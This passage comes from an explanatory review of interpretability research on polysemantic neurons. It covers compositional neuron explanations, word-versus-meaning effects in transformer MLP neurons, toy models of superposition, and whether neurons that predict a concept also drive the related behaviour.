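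The search starts with single concepts and keeps the ten best matches. It then repeatedly extends each match with another concept using AND, OR or NOT, keeping the ten best each time, up to a limit of ten concepts per formula. The score is intersection over union, described earlier. For one unit, the best single concept was "bullring", with a score of 0.05. A formula of ten concepts scored 0.17 and covered baseball fields, tennis courts and other sports grounds, but not football fields. The unit responded to a fairly ordinary category, although the single-concept label had made it look like a bullring detector.

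Mu and Andreas inspected the formulas for 128 randomly chosen units:

| What the formula described | Units | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Things with related names | 50 | Towers |
| Things that look alike but have unrelated names | 28 | Cradle OR bus OR fire escape |
| A narrower version of a labelled concept | 10 | (Water OR river) AND NOT blue |
| At least some unrelated things | 40 | Mixtures with no visible link |

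The unit responds to vertical rails, which a cradle, a bus and a fire escape have in common. The formula lists the three objects because the annotators had no label for rails. Mu and Andreas found a common visual property for 28 (41%) of the 68 units whose formulas joined things with unrelated names. So unrelated names are poor evidence that a unit responds to separate concepts, at least in this classifier.

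These counts rely on judgement after the fact, so some of the 28 common properties may be themes that would fail a test on new pictures, and some of the 40 mixtures may have a common property that Mu and Andreas missed. The formulas also describe the units only roughly. The average score rose from 0.059 for single concepts to 0.099 for formulas of up to ten, so only about a tenth of the pixels that matched the formula or strongly activated the unit did both. The score would rise somewhat even for a unit with no clear meaning, because allowing more concepts can only improve the best match.

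Later work points out two more limits. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, note that the formulas cover only a unit's highest activations, and propose finding a separate formula for each of several ranges of activation. *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out that keeping only the ten best candidates at each step may miss the best formula, but checking every possibility in Mu and Andreas's setting would take about $2.8 \times 10^{14}$ operations. One of its example formulas, "(cat OR car) AND white", would describe a unit that responds to both cats and cars, but only when they are white.

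Mu and Andreas tested some formulas on altered pictures. One unit that contributes to the answer "clean room" also responds to ice and igloos. When they pasted an igloo into a picture of a corridor, the classifier changed its answer from "corridor" to "clean room". Other classifiers did not make this mistake. The formula led to a correct prediction about this network, but the test doesn't show whether the unit responds to igloos and clean rooms as separate concepts or to something they share. Both are mostly white, so pasting in a white refrigerator would help test whether the shared feature is colour.

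The inputs that activate a neuron can also be linked by the answer they lead the network to give. Mu and Andreas studied a second network, also not a transformer, that reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. One neuron fires when the second sentence mentions eating, sitting or sleeping but the first does not mention sitting. In the training data, such verbs often appear in contradictions, so "words that suggest a contradiction" may describe what they have in common better than "everyday activities".

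### How much sharing comes from a shared word?

In language models, a shared word is easier to test than an abstract theme. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?*, by Ait Hou and Hwa, compares the effects of sharing a word and sharing a meaning. It covers nine transformers, from BERT with 110 million parameters to LLaMA-2 with 70 billion, and measures MLP neuron activations at the last token of the target word.

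Ait Hou and Hwa took sentences from SemCor, a collection in which people have marked the meaning of each word. They selected 407 nouns and verbs with two clearly different meanings, and paired sentences in four ways. The sentences below are invented to illustrate the pairs.

| Word | Meaning | First sentence | Second sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same | Same | The bank approved the loan | My bank raised its fees |
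| Same | Different | The bank approved the loan | We fished from the bank |
| Different | Same | The bank approved the loan | The lender raised its fees |
| Different | Different | The bank approved the loan | The violin was out of tune |

For each type of pair, they calculated the average cosine similarity $M$ between the two sets of neuron activations. They then combined the four averages into a lexical ratio:

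$$R = \frac{M_{\text{same word}} - M_{\text{same meaning}}}{M_{\text{both same}} - M_{\text{both different}}}$$

In the numerator, "same word" refers to one word used with different meanings, and "same meaning" refers to different words that share a meaning. In LLaMA-2-70B, the "same word" average was 0.117 and the "same meaning" average was 0.076, a difference of 0.041. The ratio was 0.45, so the denominator must be about 0.041 / 0.45 = 0.091.

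A ratio of 0.45 does not mean that the word accounts for 45% of the similarity. Suppose that sharing a word adds $L$ to the similarity, sharing a meaning adds $S$, and sharing both adds $L + S$. The ratio is then

$$R = \frac{L - S}{L + S}$$

For LLaMA-2-70B, $L + S = 0.091$ and $L - S = 0.041$, so $L = 0.066$ and $S = 0.025$. Sharing a word therefore raises the similarity more than twice as much as sharing a meaning does, and accounts for about 73% of the combined effect. A ratio of zero would mean that word and meaning matter equally, not that the word has no effect.

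In all nine models, pairs with the same word but different meanings were more similar on average than pairs with the same meaning but different words. The ratio tended to fall with depth, though not always steadily. In GPT-2, it fell from 0.74 in the first layer to 0.29 in the last, so the word's share of the combined effect fell from 87% to about 65%. In ELECTRA, it fell to 0.25 in the middle of the model, then rose to 0.54 in the last layer.

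Part of this result is almost unavoidable, because a language model starts with the same vector for "bank" whatever the word means. Ait Hou and Hwa calculated a ratio of 0.71 for GPT-2's input vectors, only slightly less than in the first layer. They see the small increase as evidence that the model amplifies the effect of the word. But from the second layer on, the ratio is lower than at the input, so GPT-2 seems to get most of the effect from its input vectors and then gradually reduce it.

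The position where they measured the activations also matters. GPT-2, Pythia and LLaMA process text from left to right. In "The bank was steep", they process "bank" without access to "was steep", so their neurons can't yet reflect which meaning is intended. BERT and ELECTRA can also use the words that follow, and the ratio initially fell faster in these models. Measuring later in the sentence might therefore show a smaller effect of the word in the left-to-right models.

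Ait Hou and Hwa repeated the comparison with 20 nouns in Wikipedia articles, using GPT-2, BERT and Pythia-1B. In every layer, a shared word again produced more similarity than a shared meaning, so the result isn't specific to SemCor's older texts.

### Neurons that distinguish meanings

The ratio describes a whole layer, so Ait Hou and Hwa also examined individual neurons. For each neuron and ambiguous word, they took the difference between the neuron's average activations for the two meanings and divided it by the neuron's usual variation. They call a neuron sense-selective if the result is above 2, and sense-blind if it is below 0.5 and the neuron is reasonably active. Fewer than 1% of neurons in each layer of the 12-layer models are sense-selective.

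The cut-off is high, but the samples are small, averaging about ten sentences per meaning, with only five for some words. If activations followed a bell curve, random variation would push about 0.03% of neurons over the cut-off with ten sentences per meaning, but more than 1% with five. Most of the sense-selective neurons for typical words are therefore probably real, but many of those for the rarest words could be due to chance.

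Probes on random groups of neurons identified the correct meaning 69% of the time, compared with 91% for sense-selective neurons and 42% for sense-blind ones. Many neurons that don't individually pass the test for sense selectivity must therefore still carry weak information about meaning.

Ait Hou and Hwa searched for word-tracking neurons without using the labels for meaning, by looking for neurons that respond consistently to one word and differently to others. In GPT-2, 67% of these were sense-blind and only 0.1% were sense-selective. This supports the idea that some neurons respond to a word whatever it means.

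The researchers then replaced neurons' activations with their averages to test whether the two groups affect the model differently. They replaced activations at the target word across all of GPT-2's layers, using 53 words and 142 neurons per group. The table shows the change in perplexity, a measure of prediction error, on sentences with each meaning. The last row shows the size of the difference between the two changes, which Ait Hou and Hwa call specificity.

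| Effect of ablation | Neurons selective for A | Neurons selective for B | Sense-blind neurons | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Change for meaning A | +0.55 | +0.10 | −0.07 | −0.64 |
| Change for meaning B | −0.10 | +2.62 | +0.17 | −0.32 |
| Specificity | 0.66 | 2.52 | 0.24 | 0.32 |

The sense-selective neurons had an average specificity of 1.59, which is 6.6 times that of the sense-blind neurons and about five times that of random neurons. The evidence is much stronger for meaning B than for meaning A. Ablating the neurons for A raised the error on A by 0.55, but ablating random neurons lowered it by 0.64, so the increase could be noise.

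Other tests gave similar results. GPT-2 chose words that fit the correct meaning 73% of the time. Ablating sense-selective neurons lowered this by 8 percentage points, while ablating sense-blind ones lowered it by less than one point. In a separate test of ten words in layer 6, ablating sense-selective neurons was 5 to 72 times as specific as ablating sense-blind neurons.

The contrast is weaker in larger models. In models with up to 345 million parameters, ablating sense-selective neurons changed next-token probabilities three to five times as much as ablating sense-blind or random neurons. In the models with 12 and 13 billion parameters, the change was only 1.2 to 2.1 times as large. The absolute changes were also tiny. Larger models may spread information about meaning over more neurons, so that each group matters less, but the study doesn't test this.

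Separating the two groups has had small practical benefits so far. Ait Hou and Hwa tried to change a model's prediction for one meaning of a word without changing it for the other, using ROME, a method that edits the model's weights. Restricting the edit to sense-selective neurons raised the selectivity score from 0.519 to 0.540. The improvement was statistically significant but would probably make little difference in practice.

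### Does removing the word remove the problem?

Ait Hou and Hwa also tried to remove the effect of the word from a whole layer. For 62 words, they subtracted the average activations for a synonym from those for the word, and found the directions that best captured these differences. Removing the 20 most important directions reduced the lexical ratio by 37% in GPT-2 and 51% in Pythia-1B. Removing 50 made synonyms more similar to each other than the different meanings of a single word were.

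That would mean the word's effect is concentrated in a small part of the layer, but the detailed figures conflict. The paper reports that similarity rose for pairs with the same word and fell for synonyms, which would have widened the gap between them instead of closing it. Some of these figures must have the wrong sign. Any narrowing of the gap would also be partly a result of the method, since removing the directions that separate words from their synonyms should make synonyms look more alike.

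Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) do not remove the effect either. *Rethinking Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoders Through the Representation of Polysemous Words* points out that standard measures of SAE quality don't show whether a feature distinguishes the meanings of a word. Ait Hou and Hwa found that 18% to 36% of the SAE features active for an ambiguous word responded about equally to both meanings, depending on the model and layer. An SAE for GPT-2 with 128,000 features did no better overall than one with 32,000. These SAEs read the residual stream, so the figures are not percentages of MLP neurons.

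Ait Hou and Hwa describe features that respond equally to both meanings of a word as blending those meanings, but a feature can respond this way for other reasons. A feature for nouns should fire on "bank" in texts about loans and in texts about rivers, yet it would represent only one concept. One of their examples fires on 232 ambiguous words, including "foot", "church" and "dance", and on almost half of all inputs. They conclude that it represents the form of words, but a feature that fires on so many words cannot be identifying any particular one. The range of 18% to 36% is therefore the share of features that fail to distinguish meanings, whether or not they respond to a specific word.

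Some neurons flagged as polysemantic may really be detecting a single word. To account for this, Ait Hou and Hwa lowered the polysemanticity scores of GPT-2 neurons that were among the 50 best detectors of a word. This reclassified 6.5% of the flagged neurons in layer 6, and 10.4% on average across layers. They consider these figures low estimates because each word may have more than 50 such neurons. They also found that 57% of the pairs of inputs that activated flagged neurons shared a word, but their data contains many sentences for each ambiguous word, so pairs that share a word are much more common there than in ordinary text.

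The correction therefore leaves about nine in ten of the flagged neurons unexplained. It also needs sentences in which people have labelled the meanings, so researchers can't yet apply it to arbitrary text. It can't explain neurons that respond to unrelated phrases with no word in common, such as the Pythia neuron that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven". The four-way comparison uses unrelated words with unrelated meanings only as the baseline, so the lexical ratio can't show how much they overlap or why.

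## Why does training place several concepts on one neuron?

The usual explanation for polysemantic neurons is that a language model deals with far more concepts than any of its layers has neurons. But a model could also handle this shortage by ignoring the less useful concepts, so we also need to know why sharing neurons works better than leaving concepts out. Elhage and colleagues showed why with a toy autoencoder, a network that compresses its input and then tries to reproduce it.

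### Two features in one dimension

The input is a list $f$ of feature values, most of them zero. A matrix $W$ compresses it into a shorter vector $h = Wf$, so each column of $W$ is the direction of one feature. The transpose of the same matrix then reconstructs the list:

$$\hat f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top W f + b)$$

Training adjusts $W$ and the bias $b$ to minimise the squared error, weighted by the importance of each feature.

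The smallest interesting case has two features and one hidden dimension. Suppose that each feature is present in 5% of inputs, always with the value 1, that both matter equally, and that $b = 0$. There are three natural choices for $W$:

- **Drop one feature, (1, 0).** The model reproduces the first feature and misses the second whenever it is present, for an error of 1.
- **Opposite directions, (1, −1).** If only the first feature is present, $h = 1$ and $W^\top h = (1, -1)$, which ReLU turns into the correct answer, (1, 0). The second feature alone works the same way. If both are present they cancel, and the model outputs (0, 0) instead of (1, 1), for an error of 2.
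- **The same direction, (1/√2, 1/√2).** Either feature alone gives the output (½, ½), for an error of ½. Both together give (1, 1), which is correct.

If the features are independent, both are present in 0.25% of inputs and exactly one is present in 9.5%. If they usually occur together, both might be present in 4% and exactly one in 2%. These rates give the following average errors.

| Choice | Independent features | Both present in 4% of inputs |
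|---|---|---|
| Drop one feature | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Opposite directions | 2 × 0.0025 = 0.005 | 2 × 0.04 = 0.08 |
| Same direction | ½ × 0.095 = 0.0475 | ½ × 0.02 = 0.01 |

Features that share a dimension point in opposite directions if they rarely occur together, and in the same direction if they often do. In both cases, sharing the dimension is better than dropping a feature.

Sharing a neuron works better when features are rare. Dropping a feature gives an expected loss of $p$, the probability that it is present, while storing two features in opposite directions gives an expected loss of $2p^2$ if they are independent. The loss from sharing is therefore ten times smaller when $p$ is 5%, and 500 times smaller when $p$ is one in a thousand. Even a relatively unimportant feature can be worth including. At 5%, opposite directions beat dropping the second feature as long as it is at least about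 a nineteenth as important as the first.

The ReLU is essential because, without it, the first feature alone would produce the output (1, −1), and storing the features in opposite directions would give a loss of 0.1, twice the loss from dropping a feature. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) analyse the same example in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* and find that the best linear reconstruction from opposite directions explains only half of each feature's variance, however rare the features are. With a ReLU, the share approaches 100% as the features become rarer, and is about 95% when each feature is active 5% of the time.

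If both features are present with probability $q$, the loss is $2q$ when they have opposite directions and $p - q$ when they have the same direction. These are equal when $q = p/3$, so opposite directions are better unless the second feature is present in more than a third of the inputs that contain the first. Independent features would occur together in only 5% of those inputs, so two features can occur together several times as often as chance predicts and still be better represented in opposite directions. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) reaches the related conclusion that units in sparse autoencoders merge features that are likely to occur together, whether or not the features are positively correlated.

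Training produces these arrangements. Elhage and colleagues trained models to represent five features of differing importance in two hidden dimensions. When the features were always present, the two most important each had their own dimension and the other three were not represented. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, the four most important formed two opposite pairs. At 90%, the model represented all five, arranged as a pentagon. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) trained a model in which two opposite pairs had cosine similarities of −0.9998 and −0.9999, where −1 means exactly opposite.

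The result does not depend entirely on this model. Shi and colleagues describe another toy model, with a different loss, in which features of intermediate importance share dimensions if their kurtosis is above 3. Kurtosis measures how much of a quantity's variation comes from rare, extreme values, and is 3 for a bell curve. A feature that equals 1 in 5% of cases and 0 in the rest has a kurtosis of about 18.

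Two features in a single dimension can only point the same way or opposite ways, but a wide layer has room for many directions that barely overlap. Two random directions in a space of 3,072 dimensions typically have a dot product of about 0.02 in magnitude, so 20 other features active at full strength change a feature's measured value by only about 0.08. A small negative bias followed by a ReLU can remove most of this interference.

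### From hidden dimensions to neurons

The ReLU in this model acts on the reconstructed features, not on $h$, so one could rotate $h$ without changing any output. The hidden dimensions are therefore not neurons, and they resemble coordinates of the residual stream more than units of an MLP layer.

A single ReLU neuron can't represent two concepts using weights of opposite signs. If a neuron had a weight of 1 for "cat" and −1 for "dog", its activation would be zero for dogs, just as it is for inputs with neither animal. A gated neuron could represent both concepts this way, since its activation can be strongly negative.

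ReLU neurons can share features in combinations instead. Suppose neuron A fires on features 1 and 3, and neuron B fires on features 2 and 3. The next layer can read feature 1 as ReLU(A − B), feature 2 as ReLU(B − A) and feature 3 as ReLU(A + B − 1). It reads each feature correctly when that feature occurs alone, so two neurons can represent three features. The neurons for "social security" in Pythia, described earlier, seem to work similarly. The worst mistake happens when features 1 and 2 occur together, because the next layer reads them as feature 3. Features 1 and 2 share no neuron, so the rule that features which rarely occur together share a dimension as opposites doesn't apply directly to neurons.

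Elhage and colleagues also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden layer. The first was still trained only to copy its input. Many neurons represented a single feature when features were common, and more became polysemantic as features became rarer. But the hidden ReLU did not help this network copy its input, and the network bypassed it where possible, so the network is a poor model of an MLP layer.

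They then had the network output the absolute value of every feature, a task that requires the ReLU. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since $|x| = \mathrm{ReLU}(x) + \mathrm{ReLU}(-x)$, so the network's 40 neurons would be enough for only 20 of the 100 features it had to handle. Elhage and colleagues judged from plots of the weights how many features each neuron served.

| How often each feature is present | Neurons |
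|---|---|
| 100% or 30% of inputs | Each serves one feature |
| 10% | A few are slightly polysemantic |
| 3% | A few are highly polysemantic and serve unimportant features |
| 1% | More are polysemantic |
| 0.1% | All are highly polysemantic |

This is the most relevant of the toy results, because the units are neurons in the sense used here and the network has to compute with them. At intermediate levels, the most important features tended to have dedicated neurons. Many other neurons had a large weight for one feature and small weights for several more. Their strongest activations would almost all come from the main feature, and weaker ones from a mixture. The Gemma neurons in the first section showed the same pattern.

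### When interference helps

Real concepts are not independent. Elhage and colleagues trained their original autoencoder on features that always occurred together and on features that never did. When the autoencoder had enough dimensions, it gave features that occurred together perpendicular directions, so they did not interfere. With fewer dimensions, it placed their directions side by side, and with fewer still, it merged them into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to take opposite directions.

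Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, replaced the invented features with words. They cut Wikipedia articles into passages of 20 lines or paragraphs and recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in each. Such a record is called a bag of words because it ignores their order. The words served as features, so the researchers knew the true features and these occurred together as they do in real text. They trained the same kind of autoencoder, which reads word $i$ by applying a ReLU to

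$$\lVert w_i\rVert^2 f_i + \sum_{j \neq i} (w_i \cdot w_j)\, f_j + b_i$$

The sum is the interference from other words, and it need not be harmful. If "December" and "Christmas" have similar directions, a passage that contains both words gives a stronger reading for "Christmas" than "Christmas" alone would. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. When "December" appears without "Christmas", the negative bias and the ReLU can suppress the false reading. The months' directions form a circle, so their effects on "Christmas" almost cancel out in a passage that lists all twelve.

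The word "Beatles" shows how strong this effect can be. The autoencoder reproduced it very poorly when it was the only word in the input, but in real passages it explained more than half of the variance in whether the word was present. The surrounding words improved the reconstruction in 81% of the passages that contained "Beatles". The autoencoder was using related words, including the band members' surnames, as evidence for the band's name.

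With only 200 hidden dimensions, the words' directions formed clusters such as sports terms, proper names and verbs. The clusters were weaker with 800 dimensions, but they reappeared when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a common training technique that penalises large weights. Reading 10,000 words separately requires each to have a direction of length about one, so the squared weights add up to about 10,000. Projecting the words onto the 800 main patterns of co-occurrence requires a total of only 800. Weight decay therefore favours the projection, in which related words support one another.

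Both kinds of sharing can exist in one model. In an autoencoder with 800 dimensions, a linear readout could explain at least half the variance of each of the 522 most frequent words, while another 4,073 words needed a nonlinear readout to reach that threshold. In a smaller experiment, 12 features co-occurred in the same circular pattern as the months. The autoencoder arranged them in a circle when it had fewer than six dimensions and in opposite pairs when it had between six and ten. With 12, it gave each feature its own direction.

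The study explains why a compressed model might put related words close together, but its autoencoder is far simpler than a language model and has no neurons in its hidden layer. Its clusters come from words appearing in the same passages. Words with similar meanings often appear together, so the clusters look semantic, but meaning has no separate effect in this setting. Prieto and colleagues also lack a full theory of when a model will use constructive interference and when it will filter interference out.

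### Cat, dog and tax law

Whether cat and dog features should be allies or opposites depends on what they track. Cats and dogs are alike and appear in similar texts, so "this passage mentions cats" and "this passage mentions dogs" are often both true. However, "this word refers to a cat" and "this word refers to a dog" are almost never true of the same word. The vector at one token can carry both sorts of feature, because attention brings in information from the rest of the passage.

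The two concepts can also have the same sign on one neuron and opposite signs on another. Suppose one gated neuron has an activation of 1 for both cats and dogs, and another has 1 for cats and −1 for dogs. "Cat" is then (1, 1) and "dog" is (1, −1). These directions are perpendicular, so the concepts share both neurons without interfering. The first neuron responds to pets, and the second distinguishes cats from dogs. A count of shared neurons would show complete overlap but not the lack of interference.

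When a model has too few dimensions and has to store features in pairs of opposites, pairing unrelated features gives a lower loss. Suppose a model has two dimensions for four features, each present in 5% of inputs. "Cat" and "dog" occur together in 1% of inputs, and all other pairs are independent. Pairing cat with dog and tax law with violins gives a loss of 2 × 0.01 + 2 × 0.0025 = 0.025. Pairing cat with tax law and dog with violins gives a loss of only 0.01. Elhage and colleagues saw the same preference when they trained a model on two groups of three features, where the features in each group always occurred together. Training often placed every feature opposite one from the other group.

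This suggests that unrelated concepts share neurons, rather than related ones, and that the choice among unrelated partners is nearly arbitrary. If two independent features each appear in one input in a thousand, placing them on the same neuron adds an expected error of two in a million. A partner that never appeared with the feature would add no error, but the improvement is tiny. One model could therefore pair "cat" with tax law, and another could pair it with violins.

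As described earlier, related concepts share more neurons than unrelated ones in real models, so packing together features that rarely co-occur can't be the whole explanation. Constructive interference would add sharing between concepts that often occur together. Related concepts can also share neurons because reasoning about them requires the same quantity. Prieto and colleagues trained a small network to give the direction from one US city to another. No pair of cities appeared more than once, so the network could not learn from co-occurrence which cities belonged together. It still learned to represent every city by its coordinates, and a linear probe could predict the locations of held-out cities. Removing the coordinates lowered accuracy from 98% to 22%, while removing everything else lowered it only to 93%. Any neuron that carries longitude in such a network will respond to many cities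 even though it represents one quantity.

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) draws a similar distinction. Marine biology and abstract algebra might share dimensions only because they rarely appear together, while the days of the week might share them because the model has to represent their order. An interpretability researcher would want to separate marine biology from abstract algebra, but separating the days could destroy useful information about how they are related.

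### Sharing by accident

Polysemanticity may not require a shortage of neurons. In *What Causes Polysemanticity?*, Lecomte and colleagues (2024) found that neurons can become polysemantic even when there are enough for every feature to have its own. An earlier post on this work, *Incidental polysemanticity*, explains the process using an autoencoder like that of Elhage and colleagues, with at least as many hidden units as features.

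Random starting weights make each feature slightly stronger on one unit than on the others. Training includes an L1 penalty proportional to the total size of the activations. The penalty shrinks all of a feature's weights at the same rate, while the benefit of representing the feature makes large weights grow faster than small ones, so the largest weight grows and the others fall to zero. If "dog" and "aeroplane" start out strongest on the same unit, that unit may end up representing both.

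With $n$ features and $m$ units, two given features start out strongest on the same unit with probability $1/m$, and there are about $n^2/2$ pairs. In half of these collisions, the weights have opposite signs, so the ReLU on the output can tell the features apart and nothing separates them. In the other half, the features interfere until at least one of them loses the unit. The expected number of polysemantic units is therefore about

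$$\frac{n^2}{2} \times \frac{1}{m} \times \frac{1}{2} = \frac{n^2}{4m}$$

For 256 features, the formula gives 64 polysemantic units in a layer of 256, or 4 in a layer of 4,096. Experiments across this range agreed fairly well with the formula. These accidents are hard to prevent by making a layer wider. Units are no longer scarce once there are as many of them as features, but by this formula the layer would need more than 16,000 units to bring the expected number of accidents below one.

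The main weakness is that the training data never contains two features at once, so sharing a neuron carries no penalty. A commenter on the post predicted that polysemanticity would fall sharply, perhaps to zero, if features sometimes occurred together. The researchers replied that most unrelated features rarely do, but agreed that it would be good to test how much this matters. The worked example suggests that both are partly right. When a spare unit is available, sharing is worse than separating the features, but for very rare features the difference is so small that training might take a long time to separate them.

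The L1 penalty is also uncommon in language models. It is used here to make each feature settle on a single unit, because without it every unit would respond a little to every feature. Lecomte and colleagues found that noise in the activations can also make features share a unit by accident. Ordinary nonlinearities might have a similar effect, but the post leaves that open.

Other toy experiments also show that the amount of sharing depends partly on where training starts and the path it takes, not only on which solution has the lowest error. In *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models* (2022), networks that began training with negative biases had neurons about as monosemantic as those in the best network trained with an L1 penalty, and had a lower error. *Incidental polysemanticity* suggests using this path dependence to repair a shared neuron after training by copying it, halving the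 output weights of both copies, adding a little noise to their input weights and training briefly again. Each copy might then specialise in one feature, but the post does not test this.

### Polysemantic neurons without superposition

As the first section noted, neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. There are at least three ways this could happen.

The features may not line up with the neurons, as in the first section's example of two features at 45 degrees to the neuron axes. The nonlinearity creates an incentive to align them, but it can be weak. If two features rarely occur together, putting them on separate neurons may prevent only a few errors, and noise in training could outweigh that benefit.

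In some cases, mixing features is part of the computation. A network can calculate the product of two numbers from the squares of their sum and difference, using the identity given for gated neurons in the first section. Suppose it multiplies a parcel's weight by the distance it travels. A neuron that responds to the sum would fire on heavy parcels and on long distances. A researcher who varied one property at a time might call it polysemantic, although there are only two features and the calculation needs their sum. This could explain some neurons that respond to related concepts, but it is less convincing for a neuron that fires on "prime factors" and "International Coven".

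The layer may also represent information in a form other than directions. A neuron could have an activation of 1 for weekdays and 2 for chemical elements, with later layers distinguishing the two levels. Or a group of ten neurons could identify 1,024 people by which neurons were on. Each neuron would fire on 512 people who might have nothing in common, and no direction would correspond to a single person. Such theoretical constructions often need weights more precise than computers normally store, so training is unlikely to find those exact solutions. The success of linear probes also suggests that models represent much of their information as directions.

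Finally, *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) suggests that splitting words into tokens, which happens before the first layer, can contribute to polysemanticity. For example, if "Coven" is a token, it could begin both "Covenant" and "Coventry", and a neuron that responded to it would seem to respond to both treaties and an English city. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* points out that earlier work on the causes of polysemanticity did not check whether the inputs that activate a neuron share a word.

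### Which predictions have been tested in transformers?

The explanations make different predictions about which concepts will share neurons.

| Cause | Concepts that should share | Evidence from transformers |
|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Rare concepts that seldom occur together, mostly unrelated | Early neurons in Pythia fit this |
| Constructive interference | Concepts that often occur together | Related features cluster, but this is not a test of neurons |
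| A common quantity | Concepts that the model compares or calculates with in the same way, even if they never meet | Overlap between similar reasoning tasks fits this |
| Accidents of initialisation | Random pairs, different in each training run | No direct test |
| Features not aligned with neurons | Any concepts, even in a layer with few features | No direct test |

The neurons that respond to two-word phrases in Pythia fit the scarcity explanation best. There are far more phrases than neurons, each phrase is rare, and two different phrases can't end at the same token, so a neuron never has to respond to two of them at once. Gurnee and colleagues show examples from neuron 0 in layer 1 of every Pythia model they studied. If they chose that neuron only for its index, responding to many phrases must be common in that layer. But an accident of initialisation could also put two unrelated phrases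 on one neuron, so such examples don't identify the cause.

If neurons share concepts because there are too few neurons, adding more should also make each one easier to interpret. This happened in the *Sparse Transformer* experiments described earlier, but the improvement was modest. The wider model may still have had too few neurons, or scarcity may be only part of the cause.

Shi and colleagues discuss another test, based on how a language model's error falls as the model becomes wider. A toy model of superposition predicts that the error is roughly inversely proportional to the width, and measurements on several open language models fit this. However, the test treats vocabulary tokens as the features and uses the matrix that produces the final scores, so it doesn't measure what MLP neurons represent.

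The evidence for constructive interference in transformers is indirect. Researchers have found clusters of related features in language models, and features for the months arranged in a circle. The bag-of-words autoencoder reproduces both patterns, but they are arrangements of directions, which could involve many neurons or few. The overlap between "phone" and "subscriber" in RoBERTa, described earlier, is closer to direct evidence, although some of the sentences may have contained both words.

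Training the same model several times could help separate accidents from the other causes. If co-occurrence determines which concepts share a neuron, the same combinations should recur across copies, while accidental combinations should vary. In the GPT-2 experiments described earlier, few neurons recurred in every copy, and most of those had clear meanings, as expected if polysemantic neurons were accidents. But scarcity would produce a similar result for rare concepts, because a rare concept can share a neuron with almost any unrelated concept. Shi and colleagues conclude that nobody has measured how much each cause contributes to polysemanticity in a trained model.

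## Do the neurons that best predict a concept also drive the behaviour linked to it?

A neuron's activation can be excellent evidence that a text is about dogs even if the neuron has no influence on what the model writes about dogs. The reverse is also possible. A neuron that is active in every language is no evidence that a text is in French, but removing it might damage the model's French. All four combinations of prediction and effect occur among the MLP neurons already described:

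| Predicts a concept | Effect when altered | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Well | Large | A neuron for French in the smallest Pythia model |
| Well | Small | A neuron for French in the 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia model |
| Poorly | Large | A last-layer neuron in GPT-2 medium that seems to adjust the model's confidence on any subject |
| Poorly | Small | Neurons in the OPT models that never fire |

### Why prediction and effect come apart

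A neuron may predict a concept without driving the linked behaviour because it only responds to something the model has computed elsewhere. If earlier layers have already raised the score of "barks", a later neuron that responds to this increase will fire whenever the text is about dogs, but removing it will leave "barks" as likely as before. A neuron may also write to a direction that later layers don't use.

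Backup neurons can hide a neuron's real effect. Suppose that three neurons each raise the score of "barks" by 2 relative to "meows", and that no other next word is possible. The gap of 6 gives "barks" a probability of 99.8%. Removing any one neuron leaves a gap of 4 and a probability of 98.2%, so each neuron looks almost irrelevant. Removing all three lowers the probability to 50%.

A neuron that predicts a concept poorly can affect the linked behaviour more than one that predicts it well. Suppose neuron A's activation usually varies by 0.2 and rises by 2 on texts about dogs, while neuron B's usually varies by 1 and rises by 0.5, so that A detects these texts far more reliably, almost perfectly. If each unit of A's activation adds 0.1 to the model's score for the word "barks" and each unit of B's adds 3, then on texts about dogs A raises the score by 0.2 and B raises it by 1.5. A researcher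 using a probe to select neurons would choose A, although B's effect on the score is more than seven times as large.

In this example, how well a neuron predicts the concept depends on how far its activation rises compared with its usual variation. Its effect on behaviour depends on the size of that rise multiplied by how strongly the rest of the model responds to it. Ranking neurons by prediction can therefore give a very different order from ranking them by effect.

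### Selective units in image classifiers

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, tested the link in three image classifiers, none of them a transformer. They defined a unit's class selectivity as

$$\text{selectivity} = \frac{\mu_{\max} - \mu_{\text{rest}}}{\mu_{\max} + \mu_{\text{rest}}}$$

Here $\mu_{\max}$ is the unit's average activation on the class that activates it most, and $\mu_{\text{rest}}$ is its average on all other classes. A unit that averages 0.9 on cats and 0.1 on everything else scores 0.8. The researchers set each unit to zero and measured how much the network's error rose.

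In a network that reads handwritten digits, the rank correlation between a unit's selectivity and the damage from removing it was only 0.095. In a network that classifies small photographs, it was −0.428, so removing more selective units tended to do less damage. Most of that negative correlation came from the early layers, and there was no relationship in the later layers. Results were similar for mutual information, which also gives high scores to units that carry information about several classes, so those units weren't reliably more important either.

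Morcos and colleagues found that selective units aren't the most important ones overall, but they measured the error over all classes, so their result doesn't settle whether a unit for cats drives the recognition of cats. If there are ten equally common classes, removing a unit that helps only with cats will mainly affect a tenth of the images, while removing a unit that helps with every class can affect all of them. The cat unit could therefore rank low in overall importance even if it is vital for recognizing cats.

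Removing one unit at a time also leaves in place any other units that could do the same job. *Towards falsifiable interpretability research* (2020) describes later work that addressed this. Amjad and colleagues got the same result for single units, but when they removed several at once, selectivity appeared mildly beneficial. Leavitt and Morcos instead penalised class selectivity during training, and found that networks didn't need it and that learning it sometimes made them worse. This suggests that networks can do without selective units, but a network that does learn them may still rely on them.

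### Encoded information and used information

A model encodes a property if a probe can read it from the activations, and uses the property if changing those activations changes the output in the corresponding way. Antverg and Belinkov (2021), in *On the Pitfalls of Analyzing Individual Neurons in Language Models*, compared encoding with use in multilingual BERT. By "neuron" they mean one of the 768 coordinates of the hidden state, not a unit of an MLP layer.

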